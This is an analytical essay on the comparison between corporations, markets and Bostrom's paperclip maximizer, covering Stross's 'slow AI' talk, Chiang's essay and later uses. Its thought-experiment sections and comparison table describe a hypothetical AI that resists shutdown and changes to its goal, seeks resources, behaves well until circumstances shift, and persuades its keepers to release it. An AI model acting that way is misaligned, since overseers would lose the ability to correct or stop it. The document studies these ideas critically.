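# Corporations and capitalism as real-life paperclip maximizers

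## The paperclip maximizer and the claim that it already exists

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which uses up everything else to do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2003, and it has become the standard example of how a machine could cause disaster without malice. Since the 2010s, a number of writers have argued that such maximizers already exist. Some apply the claim to individual corporations that pursue profit, and others to financial markets or capitalism as a whole.

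### The thought experiment

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first uses paperclips as an example of an arbitrary goal. Artificial minds need not have human motives, so a very capable machine might have no goal except manufacturing paperclips, and might resist any attempt to change that goal. He later describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing such a machine's goals. Without malice, and without anyone having intended it, the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips were chosen deliberately, because nobody is likely to design a machine with that goal and because paperclips have none of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning a war.

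The paperclip story depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final one. Most people don't enjoy filing a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. Bostrom uses this example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he developed the paperclip story into two theses.

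According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve a pointless end as well as a noble one. A highly intelligent machine could devote itself entirely to calculating more decimals of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, but Bostrom also suspects that engineers would find it easier to give a machine the goal of calculating pi or making paperclips than anything like human values.

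Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. It also includes keeping one's present goals, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that there will be fewer of them if somebody gives it a different goal. Even a modest goal offers less protection than one would expect. If a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, there is still a small chance that it has miscounted them, so it can count again and then build better instruments for counting. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine has no other goal, even a tiny gain is worth pursuing, and so are the resources that the next check needs. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky,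 one of the first writers on AI risk, said that the maximizer doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could use.

Bostrom limits his argument for unlimited acquisition in a way that matters for companies. It applies to an agent that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. An agent that lacks the technology to do so, or that competes with others of similar power, may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. He also warns that an agent can behave well while that serves its goal, then become dangerous as soon as its situation changes.

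Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what the people affected by it, or in charge of it, want. A system can be misaligned without malfunctioning. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the legal duty to regulate AI, describes a system that pursues exactly the objective its programmers gave it and does harm because it fails to understand the context. If a video service's software maximizes viewing time and keeps tired people up until three in the morning, it is misaligned with the viewers, though the owners may be content with it. Claims about misaligned companies are ambiguous in the same way, since a company can do just what its shareholders want and still pollute its neighbours' water.

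Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess.

### The company as a machine

A corporation is a separate legal person. It can own property, sign contracts, sue, be sued and be prosecuted in its own name, as the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers explains in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012). It normally comes into being through a charter, a founding document that the state accepts or registers. It has perpetual succession, which means that it continues to exist when its members die, leave or sell their shares. Its shareholders have limited liability, so if the company collapses, they lose what they put into their shares, but creditors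 ordinarily cannot claim their other assets. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company and appoints the senior managers who run it from day to day.

"Legal person" is a technical term that doesn't imply having a mind. Kuipers would prefer "legal agent", since he doubts that a company is conscious or can feel guilt. But he thinks a large company is an agent distinct from every human being in it. His evidence is that Apple was able to get rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. Kuipers accepts that the episode was a power struggle among human managers, but he argues that a company reaches decisions through such struggles, much as competition between neurons settles what a brain does.

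The parts of the thought experiment can be compared with the parts of a company. The entries on survival, wealth and political influence come from Kuipers, and the entry on executives' pay comes from O'Reilly Media, the technology publisher founded by Tim O'Reilly.

| The paperclip maximizer | The profit-seeking company |
|---|---|
| Paperclips | Profit, or the value of the shares |
| The programmer who sets the goal | The charter, and the company law behind it |
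| Hardware and software | Employees, procedures, files and computers |
| Staying in operation | No fixed lifespan, and competition that weeds out companies which fail to survive |
| Gathering resources | Accumulating and protecting wealth |
| Resisting a change of goal | Replacing an executive who departs from the company's goals |
| Using up the Earth and its people | Externalities: costs, such as pollution, that fall on people who had no say and get no payment |
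| Human overseers | Directors and executives, who hold options on the company's own stock |
| The off switch | The regulator, with the courts and the legislature |
| Talking its keepers into releasing it | Lobbying, and spending money to influence voters |

### Earlier statements of the comparison

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described a similar danger before the paperclip maximizer was proposed. In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he warns about machines that make decisions. He illustrates the warning with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it from a company's agent as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener then extends the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning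 bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. He thinks that when an organization uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are human. He worried that people would hand their decisions over to a machine, whether of metal or of men, without first examining the principles on which it acts. Profit plays no part in the passage.

Bostrom rejected this comparison before later writers made it. On the first page of the paper that introduced the paperclip thought experiment, he writes that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects and do worse than one person at many things. He gives the example of the scientific community, with which nobody can have a real-time conversation.

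Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. *The UFAI among us*, whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", opens by asking whether an AI built out of human components would be any less frightening, then observes that most readers probably work inside one. The post's best argument is about where a company's goal comes from. Joe works for Apple and wants more money for Joe. If Joe controlled the company, it would give its money to him. Apple instead pursues money for Apple, which suggests that Joe is not in control. Commenters had two good replies. One was that the pay of American executives looks very much like Joe in control. The other was that "money for Apple" really means money for Apple's shareholders, who are people.

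The post's conclusion is milder than its title. The writer argues that companies value loyalty, status, alliances and independence, much as humans do, and infers that competition produces such values in any intelligence of a certain level, so an AI might come to resemble us. The writer conceded in the comments that "UFAI" was in the title more for emotional impact than for accuracy. Another commenter quoted the novelist Charles Stross, who had written in 2010 of a world arranged for "non-human entities with non-human goals". Yudkowsky was unimpressed, and found it amusing that people of a certain political bent saw a demonic agent in corporations but never in governments or religions. His criticism doesn't apply to Kuipers, who counts governments, churches and unions as the same kind of entity as corporations.

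A second post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, disputes Bostrom's denial directly. (The singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence escapes human control.) The post treats an organization's computers as part of the organization, along with its staff. Economists already model organizations as having preferences, and many organizations spend money on making themselves smarter. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk, had objected in conversation that no organization beats the median human at everything from composing music to proving theorems. The post replies that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count, and an oil company doesn't need to write symphonies to find oil. Companies can then be called intelligent, but only under a much weaker definition than Bostrom's. His paperclip machine is frightening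 because it would be better than people at whatever it needed to do, including things nobody had foreseen.

In January 2015 the website Edge published nearly 200 answers to the question of what to think about machines that think, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). In one of them, *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, the physicist Antony Garrett Lisi calls corporations sociopaths and "nonhuman autonomous entities" that already have legal rights and act without love for anyone. This does not alarm him much, because he thinks companies have also done a great deal of good and have mostly obeyed the law.

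Tim O'Reilly moved the comparison from companies to markets. In his book *WTF?*, published in October 2017, the chapter *Our Skynet Moment*, named after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, begins with the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011 and the bank bailouts that provoked them. In *What'd I miss?*, he summarizes the book as arguing that today's capital markets are "the first rogue AI, hostile to humanity", a claim he admits is extravagant. On his account, the machine follows an instruction to put shareholder value above everything else. The economists who argued for this instruction expected general prosperity, so they closely resemble Bostrom's well-meaning programmers. The comparison is looser in other respects. Unlike a company, a market has no charter, board or address to which a court can send a summons, and it is harder to say what would count as switching it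 off.

In December 2017, two months after O'Reilly's book, Stross gave a talk on corporations as slow AI, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay on Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligence. Most later versions of the comparison come from the talk or the essay. The comparison now also appears in passing in technical papers. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) calls a corporation an artificially intelligent entity because it solves new problems and no single manager controls it. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) compares the paperclip machine to something humans already do, the single-minded pursuit of shareholder profit.

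### Four conclusions

People who accept the comparison draw very different conclusions from it. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, distinguishes three: that companies are the real threat, that AI will be as tolerable as companies have been, and that how we control companies can teach us how to control AI. Chiang's essay adds a fourth, that people who fear AI are projecting their own traits onto it without noticing. Each conclusion needs an argument beyond the comparison itself.

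Loukides (2019), in *Maximizing paper clips*, draws the first conclusion, complaining that talk of a far-off paperclip machine diverts attention from businesses that maximize their stock price while the planet overheats. To support this, he has to show that businesses really do maximize, and that the damage comes from the maximizing rather than from, say, ordinary demand for cheap fuel. Whether AI is also dangerous is a separate question, because one harmful optimizer (a system that steers outcomes toward some measure) doesn't make another harmless. Kuipers does call the risk from intelligent robots very small, but he states this as a belief before he begins his argument about corporations.

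Lisi starts from the same premise but is reassured. He argues that the first superhuman machines will be expensive to build and power, so they will have to earn money, which under the present rules means selling people things they want. This holds only if the machines keep depending on customers and obeying the law. Lisi himself expects only that they will be motivated to serve humans "at least for a while". Bostrom had already noted that software, unlike a workforce, costs almost nothing to copy once the hardware exists, which would put a machine in a different market position from any company so far.

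Loukides also holds a version of the third view. He thinks that getting our present systems under control is the only way to learn how to keep future ones working for the common good. The lesson carries over only if the controls on companies work, and work for reasons that would still apply to an AI. O'Reilly Media gives a reason to doubt that the controls work. When a company pays its executives and directors in stock options, the people who are supposed to restrain the company have the same reward as the company itself.

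Projection is a different sort of claim because it concerns the people who are afraid, not the thing they fear. The evidence for it would have to come from what those people believe and how they came to believe it. Bostrom, on the other side, also accuses people of projection, borrowing Yudkowsky's example of old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that a giant insect would too. Bostrom picked sand grains, pi and paperclips as goals because no human has them, to stop readers from imagining the machine as a person. Chiang replies that the machine still resembles a type of human. He may be right, but the machine could still be dangerous, because people can fear a real danger for embarrassing reasons.

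## Charles Stross's argument that corporations are slow AI

Charles Stross is a British science-fiction writer whose novels, such as *Accelerando*, often deal with runaway machine intelligence. In December 2017 he gave a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, and put the text online as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2017). He described corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" and said they first appeared between 1553 and 1844. People still use the term "slow AI" for corporations.

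Stross calls the talk a polemic and says he wants to start a discussion. His argument begins with what a company is, moves on to what it pursues, and ends with a forecast of what companies will do with software.

### Companies as artificial agents

In 1844 the Joint Stock Companies Act created a public register of companies in Britain and let anyone set up a company for a fee. Before that, Stross added on stage, founders had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He doesn't explain his reference to 1553, but he may have had in mind the London merchants who paid for a voyage that reached Russia that year. They became the Muscovy Company, one of the first companies to raise money by selling shares.

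Stross takes his definition of a corporation from Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in 1793–94. Kyd describes a corporation as many individuals "united into one body", with perpetual succession and many of the legal powers of an individual, including some political rights. The extent of these powers depends on how the institution is designed, and the law can add to them later. Stross asked his audience whether this didn't sound like a piece of software. It does a little, since Kyd lists what a corporation may do, leaves the details to its designers and allows for updates. But the definition doesn't specify a purpose. It fits a monastery or a town council as well as it fits Tesla, so the claim that companies pursue money needs a separate argument.

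Stross notes that companies ran entirely on human employees for their first century and a half. A company keeps employees only as long as they can do the job, and it can replace them with other people or, increasingly, with programs, much as a body replaces its cells and can sometimes manage with a prosthesis. Stross grants that a chief executive can, to some extent, train a company to serve the executive's personal desires, but he thinks the company can also drop an executive who damages it. His example is the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had dismissed him two months before Stross's talk. However, the company did not last much longer and filed for bankruptcy in March 2018.

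Stross's argument doesn't require a company to have a mind. In a later talk in Edinburgh, which the blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes at length, he discusses the Boeing 787, an airliner with about six million parts. No engineer could design it alone, so Boeing developed a process for designing, testing and building it that doesn't rely on any one person. He likens the company to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's imaginary room in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Stross thinks Boeing has no mind "as such" but works as an "ad-hoc rules-based AI system". The "AI" in "slow AI" therefore means something artificial that pursues goals by following rules. This definition is broad enough to include a tax office, and it requires much less than the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind.

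### Why every company needs money

Stross introduces the paperclip maximizer by way of Elon Musk, who was then warning loudly about AI. He says Musk should look at his own companies. In Stross's account, Tesla is a battery maximizer, because an electric car is "a battery with wheels and seats". SpaceX maximizes the payload it puts into orbit, and cuts launch prices to sell more launches. SolarCity maximizes solar panels. Stross admitted on stage that he had picked Musk only because he was the opinionated technology billionaire of the moment, and that he would have picked Steve Jobs in 2007 or Bill Gates in 1997.

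The labels are jokes, and anyone can make more, since every business maximizes whatever it sells in this loose sense. To turn such a label into a claim, one has to say what the business would give up. A real battery maximizer would keep making batteries at a loss until its money ran out, and nobody expects Tesla to do that. Stross seems to see this, because he immediately adds that all three companies share an architecture "designed to maximize return on shareholder investment", even if they cook the planet the shareholders live on.

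Stross's central argument is that all companies share the goal of generating revenue because they need money to survive. Their overt goals vary, from making electric cars to brewing beer or selling life insurance, but a company that doesn't make money will go bankrupt, or a bigger one will take it over. Stross calls generating revenue their "implicit paperclip-maximizer goal", and in the published text he presents it as a case of instrumental convergence. He says money is as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal.

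Breathing is a poor analogy for paperclip maximizing, because paperclips are the maximizer's final goal and it never has enough of them. An agent with an instrumental goal has a reason to stop once more of the means no longer helps with the end. Mammals have to breathe, but they don't try to breathe as much as possible. The analogy therefore suggests a brewery that earns what it needs and puts the rest of its effort into making beer. Unlike air, though, money can be stored and exchanged for almost anything, which gives a company a reason to want more than it needs today. A company is therefore likely to want a lot of money, but still not an unlimited amount.

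Stross also reverses the means and the end between the two versions of the talk. In the published text, revenue is an instrumental goal. The brewery makes money so that it can brew, and a company that neglects revenue will fail to achieve "its final goal, whatever it may be". On stage he didn't use the word "instrumental", and he said that companies generally pursue revenue by pursuing their overt goal, which makes brewing the brewery's way of making money. One could test which version describes a real brewery by seeing what it did when a developer offered more for the site than beer would ever earn there. A brewery whose final goal was brewing would sell and brew somewhere else, whereas one whose final goal was money might sell and stop brewing.

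Stross adds that companies sometimes manipulate their regulators instead, so that money flows to them regardless. This doesn't show whether a company's goal is to make money or to make a product such as beer, because favorable laws would help with either.

He is also loose about which financial measure he means. Revenue, profit and return on shareholders' investment can move in opposite directions, and a company that sells below cost can double its revenue and still go bankrupt. To survive, a company has to cover its costs or find investors who will cover them. Stross's later example of Uber, which subsidized its drivers to push other private-hire firms out of business, shows that a company can put off making money for years if its backers are patient.

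Stross concedes in the talk that existing companies, unlike the "naive vision" of a paperclip maximizer, have "multiple agendas". They pursue profit and expansion into new areas as well as their overt goal, and they accommodate the desires of whoever is in charge. An agent with four goals has to trade them off, so it isn't a paperclip maximizer in Bostrom's sense. It may still be dangerous, because none of the four goals concerns the welfare of people outside the company.

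The remark about bigger predators is more convincing than the talk of goals, because it describes an outside pressure that acts on companies whatever their aims. Suppose two paper mills sell paper at $100 a ton and spend $90 a ton on making it. One spends another $8 a ton on cleaning its waste water, so it earns $2 a ton. The other lets the waste run into the river and earns $10. If the dirty mill cuts its price to $95, it still earns $5 a ton, while the clean mill has to match the price and loses $3. Eventually the clean mill stops cleaning, closes or sells itself to its rival. The dirty mill's owner need not be greedy, and may never have thought about the river, but the remaining mills behave as if they cared only about profit. Competition is the optimizer here, and it can produce maximizing behaviour even if no company has profit as its final goal.

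How far it does so depends on circumstances. If the clean mill had a patent that cut its other costs by $8 a ton, it could match the lower price and keep cleaning its water, because competition drives out companies that lose money but not always those that earn less than they could. If the law required both mills to clean their water, cleaning would no longer be a disadvantage.

Stross offers some evidence that the pressure is strong. He says the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20 by 2017. On stage he attributed the fall largely to companies taking over one another. But buyers also take over healthy companies, for reasons that have little to do with weeding out unprofitable ones. Tesla bought SolarCity in 2016, when Musk was chairman of both.

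This mechanism is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's. His machine can acquire resources without limit because it has no serious rivals, whereas Stross's companies pursue money because they have competitors. By Stross's reasoning, a company that had beaten all its competitors would be freer to use its money for other things, good or bad.

### Cars, oil and roads

Companies compete, but industries also support one another. Stross gives the example of the car industry, which he says isn't a pure paperclip maximizer on its own. But mass motoring needs petrol stations and pipelines, and these need access to the land where the oil is. In his account, this soon leads to an occupying army in Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. At home, cars bring laws against jaywalking and drink-driving. They also change town planning and encourage suburban sprawl, which is bad for buses and trams because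 these work best where people live close together.

Each industry can therefore enlarge the others' markets just by doing its own business. New roads make a car more useful, more cars burn more fuel, and in a suburb without buses almost everyone has to drive. Stross argues that car makers, oil companies, road builders and accident insurers together form a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem". He says that the drive to sell new cars has the side effect of killing about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents, a figure he takes from the World Health Organization, and that this rivals the First World War. That war killed roughly nine or ten million soldiers in a little over four years, while road accidents at this rate would take about eight years to kill as many.

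The example shows how parts that nobody would call maximizers could form a harmful whole. It is weaker evidence that this happened. The industries' interests don't all align. Insurers need people to own cars, but they also pay for the crashes. Drivers wanted cars too, and Stross calls modern ones fast, efficient and comfortable. Blaming the ecosystem for the deaths would require knowing how many would have happened anyway because people simply preferred driving to the bus, and Stross doesn't estimate this.

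The closest Stross comes to showing improper influence is the story of Ernest Marples, the British transport minister behind the railway reforms of the 1960s. The reforms closed many branch lines while road building and car sales surged, and Marples made a fortune from shares in a company that built motorways. The story is a good example of a conflict of interest, but one minister's greed would be enough to explain it.

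### What regulators did for cars

Stross credits regulation with making cars safer. In the 1930s, indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional, and the best hope of surviving a crash at 50 km/h was to be thrown clear without breaking one's neck. Seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars in the 1970s had no crumple zones, which fold up in a crash to absorb its force. Like a law that makes both paper mills clean their water, safety rules bind every manufacturer, so none loses sales to rivals that spend less on safety. Stross says regulatory agencies are the tool that current political systems prefer for stopping paperclip maximizers from running amok.

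Stross sees two ways regulation can fail. One is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. This can start innocently, because an agency that oversees a complicated technology has to hire people who understand it, and most of them come from the industry. They may then help their former colleagues, either by removing public safeguards or by adding rules that keep new competitors out. Stross's example is Ajit Pai, then head of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms. Pai had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon, and in December 2017 he voted to abolish net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

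The other is regulatory lag, when a technology changes so fast that the rules are obsolete by the time they arrive. In 2011 the European Union began to require websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that help track them. Stross thinks this would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but by 2011 websites had plenty of other ways to track people. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, said in 1995 that it went through five years' worth of change every year. At that rate, the 18 years from 1993 to 2011 amount to 90, which is why Stross calls the rule nearly a century late. Courts can be slow too. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service in December 2017, eight years after the company was founded, and Stross points out that taxi drivers can go hungry in that time.

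The car safety features that Stross praises also took decades to arrive. The delay mattered less with cars because a 1955 car was still much like a 1935 car, so a late rule was still useful. He expects the law to do worse against "true AIs" because he thinks they will evolve too fast for it.

### What Stross expects of software

Stross bases his forecast for AI on who will own it. His example is the web, which began to fill with advertising in 1995 because nobody had found a better way to pay for it. He considers this a terrible mistake. Advertisers want attention, and each person has only 168 hours a week, so the industry had to learn what each person would look at. Since people can't help looking at threats and horrors, the software that chooses what to show them learned to supply these as well. This didn't require programmers to dislike the users, because the software did whatever helped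 the companies sell advertising.

He then describes four applications that he expected to do more damage than the old slow AIs had done:

- political propaganda aimed at individual voters, with the help of data from social networks
- fake video and audio made by neural networks
- apps that use machine learning to make themselves more addictive
- apps that combine people's location with their politics, religion or sexuality and reward users for attacking them

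Stross predicted that within a decade almost anyone would be able to make a convincing fake video of someone they disliked doing something horrible, and this came true early. The attack app is the most lurid of his four examples and the one where he uses the paperclip maximizer most directly. He imagines a developer with no political cause, which is "just a paperclip maximizer doing what it does". In all four examples, people decide what the software is for, and the danger comes from their reasons.

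Before he turns to corporations, Stross rejects the idea of a singularity. He calls transhumanism, the movement that hopes to transcend human limits through technology, a "warmed-over Christian heresy". He traces it to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov and complains that its story keeps depending on a miracle at the crucial point. In 2017 he also saw little sign that human-like, self-directed AI was coming, or that anyone much wanted it. He joked on stage that a machine with a human sort of mind would sit on the sofa and watch the Super Bowl.

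The comparison with companies doesn't support any of this, and a prediction can resemble a religion and still come true. The paperclip maximizer also doesn't need a human-like mind. Stross expected "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension", no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. Bostrom could accept almost all of that, since his machine is frightening precisely because it's so unlike a person. A machine can outperform people without resembling them, just as a 737 flies much faster than a seagull.

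In his 2019 Edinburgh talk, Stross again said that he didn't believe in a self-improving "brain-in-a-box". He thought the real threat was opaque systems that absorb people's unspoken prejudices and make decisions that nobody can easily question. In a November 2023 talk, "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", he argued that the ideas of twentieth-century science fiction are leading society somewhere it probably doesn't want to go, according to *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023).

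*August 2026 AI links* (2026) quotes a more recent post by Stross on his writing habits, in which he sees no reason to credit large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with sentience. He calls them word-association mechanisms with no body and no way to connect their text to the world. He says people evolved to suspect a mind behind whatever they notice, so they suspect one behind fluent text. The quoted passage doesn't mention corporations, but it fits what he said about Boeing. He never thought a system needed a mind to pursue a goal, and whether a chatbot is sentient has little bearing on whether software like it could do harm.

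### Later uses of the phrase

Other writers quickly took up "slow AI" but mostly left out Stross's qualifications. Boing Boing (2017), a technology and culture blog, covered the talk that same month and agreed with Stross. It described companies as machines designed to optimize for one kind of growth above every moral consideration, and omitted his point that they have multiple agendas.

Tim O'Reilly, who in 2017 had called capital markets a rogue AI, applied Stross's phrase to companies in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023). He writes that people have given companies an overriding command to increase profits and shareholder value, and he blames this command for opioid marketing, obesity and climate change denial. In Stross's account, however, nobody has to give the command, because companies that fail to make money disappear. If O'Reilly is right, people could give companies a different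 command. He proposes that profit "should be an instrumental goal", which it already is in Stross's published text.

O'Reilly compares money in a business to petrol in a car, which the driver needs for the trip but which isn't the trip's purpose. He would like both companies and AI systems to satisfice, meaning to seek good enough results on several goals instead of the best possible result on one. The clean paper mill was already satisficing, and it lost $3 a ton. Although the idea is attractive, a company can treat profit as a means only if it has some protection from rivals that maximize profit, or if the same rules bind them all.

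He proposes that governments register AI models above a certain level of power, as they register companies, and require regular disclosures and audits. Protection would have to come mainly from the audits, because Britain has registered companies since 1844 and Stross traces the problem with corporations to that change.

In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) uses the phrase to make an argument about trust. He calls companies profit-maximizing machines and says the most successful ones do whatever they can to achieve that "singular goal". He worries that people will mistake a chatbot for a friend when it is a service that may be working for somebody else. If it recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether the hotel is the best choice or has paid the company that runs the chatbot. Companies already encourage this mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts,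 but software that talks like a person all day can encourage it much more effectively.

Schneier concludes that governments should regulate the companies that control AI, not the AI itself. He wants those companies to have a legal duty to act in their users' interest, as doctors and lawyers do, and he wants public bodies to build their own AI models. He argues that AI systems have no agency and that a human is always responsible for what they do, though he allows that this may not be true forever. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase he borrowed from Stross, who called companies AIs because he thought they had goals of their own and could replace any human inside them, including the one at the top. If Stross was right, a law that punishes the responsible human may only lead the company to replace that person.

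## Ted Chiang's argument that fear of AI is Silicon Valley's picture of itself

In the same month as Stross's talk, Ted Chiang, best known for the story behind the film *Arrival*, used the comparison between companies and AI to explain why technology executives fear AI, rather than to predict what AI would do, as Stross had. BuzzFeed News had asked several writers to consider the forces that shaped 2017, and in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argued that the AI Silicon Valley fears is a picture of Silicon Valley itself.

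### The strawberry machine

The essay's example is a strawberry-picking AI that Elon Musk described to *Vanity Fair*. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and it decides that the best way to do so is to destroy civilization and turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. The essay doesn't mention paperclips, but the product makes no difference to the argument, since picking strawberries is just as harmless a goal as making paperclips and becomes lethal in the same way.

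Chiang's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The feared machine pursues one goal without limit, ignores the harm it does and accepts no outside control.
2. Superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could equally well imagine it in a harmless form, so something must explain why people imagine this one.
3. Technology companies already behave like the feared machine. They try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and escape regulation.
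4. The executives who fear the machine took the same attitude when they built their companies.
5. People often fail to recognize their own behaviour, and may see it in something else instead.
6. Therefore the machine is a picture that Silicon Valley has unconsciously drawn of itself, and the fear of it doesn't show that the threat is real.

Chiang never states step 5 as a general rule, but he needs it to reach his conclusion. His separate argument about what he calls insight would make the strawberry machine implausible whatever its inventors' motives.

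For step 3, Chiang relies on examples. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things". Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Google, Facebook and Amazon had come to dominate their markets without raising prices for consumers, so they didn't meet the traditional criteria for a monopoly. These examples show that some companies were ruthless, which is enough for this step even if the companies aren't maximizers in Bostrom's strict sense.

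### Why people imagine a ruthless machine

Chiang thinks we could just as justifiably imagine superintelligence as a benevolent genie that solves all the world's problems, or as a mathematician that proves theorems too abstract for humans to understand. He concludes that the preference for the strawberry machine must come from the people who hold it.

Bostrom had already given another explanation, instrumental convergence, which holds that a machine with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), and one of his commenters applied this reasoning to the mathematician. If it cared only about proving theorems and had the power, it would turn the atoms in your body into more of its own brain to prove better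 ones. The mathematician would then be a paperclip maximizer with a different goal. Another commenter pointed out that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, nobody has grounds for assuming that most of them are safe to live with.

Instrumental convergence also explains why the feared machine has no off switch. A machine built to pick strawberries can't pick any while it is off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off, whatever its designers' politics. Chiang instead sees the missing off switch as a reflection of the libertarian motto that the question isn't who is going to let me, but who is going to stop me.

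Chiang still has a point about what the word "superintelligence" implies. Bostrom's definition mentions only performance at cognitive tasks, and a program could prove very hard theorems on request and do nothing in between. The danger arises if people build systems that pursue open-ended goals. Whether they will depends on how developers make and sell AI, which we can't work out from Elon Musk's character. People who study a risk also describe the dangerous version because their work requires it, just as a fire inspector has to imagine how buildings might burn, so their descriptions needn't reflect their own character.

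### Whether an intelligent machine would question its goal

Psychologists say patients have insight when they recognize their own illness. Chiang uses the word more broadly, for the ability to notice patterns in one's own behaviour, and he thinks it would be the best test of human-level thinking in a machine. He used to find it odd that the machines in doomsday stories could solve problems no human could, yet never stepped back to ask whether their plan was really a good idea, as nearly every adult has done.

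The difficulty is deciding what counts as "good". A man who works eighty hours a week may realize that he never sees his children, and cut his hours because he cares about them. He judges his work by something else he wants. The strawberry machine can reconsider its plan too, but it has only strawberries to judge by, and by that standard the plan is excellent. Chiang writes that it ought to realize that its plan isn't in "its or anyone else's best interests". It could easily realize that the plan is terrible for everyone else, but the plan would be against its own interests only if it wanted something besides strawberries.

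Knowing what people value is therefore different from caring about it, and the orthogonality thesis depends on this difference. A commenter on Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with an example that Yudkowsky also uses. Evolution "designed" people to have as many surviving children as possible, but hardly any of the many people who know this plan their lives around it. In the same way, a machine could know exactly what its programmers meant and go on picking strawberries. Unlike the programmers, evolution has no intentions, but the programmers' intentions still wouldn't guide the machine unless they had managed to build them into its goals.

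If someone asks a present-day chatbot whether to turn the Earth into strawberry fields, it will explain at length why not. This shows that it has the relevant knowledge, but not what it would do if something people value stood in the way of a task it was carrying out.

Some philosophers believe that a fully rational being would recognize moral truths and that recognizing them would move it to act. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reconsider its goal of producing as many strawberries as possible. Chiang doesn't argue for this view, and his own account of companies counts against it. He says the people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Alexander says much the same of Facebook. The people there know that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. If the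 intelligence of thousands of thoughtful adults isn't enough to give a company good goals, it's hard to see why intelligence alone would give them to a machine.

### Sincere fears

Chiang thinks technologists' fears of superintelligence are "probably genuine". He is tempted by a more cynical explanation, that technology giants spread the fear to distract the public from the sale of users' data to advertisers, but he rejects it. If it were true, he says, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook ought to be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was rather complacent about AI. Chiang argues that the fears show technologists can't conceive of moderation as a virtue. Musk and Bill Gates, in his view, assume that the machine would stop at nothing because they took that attitude themselves.

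Zuckerberg doesn't fit this explanation any better than he fits the cynical one. His company's motto was "Move fast and break things," so if ruthless people imagine ruthless machines, he should have feared AI, but he didn't. Bostrom was a philosopher with no market share to defend, and he was worried before Musk was. Chiang would need evidence that aggressive executives fear AI more than gentle executives or professors do, but he offers only the resemblance between the executives and the machine.

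The explanation that these warnings are a ploy has also become more plausible by Chiang's own test than it was in 2017, when the question was only about Musk and Gates. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, so the people with the most to sell were now among those giving the warnings.

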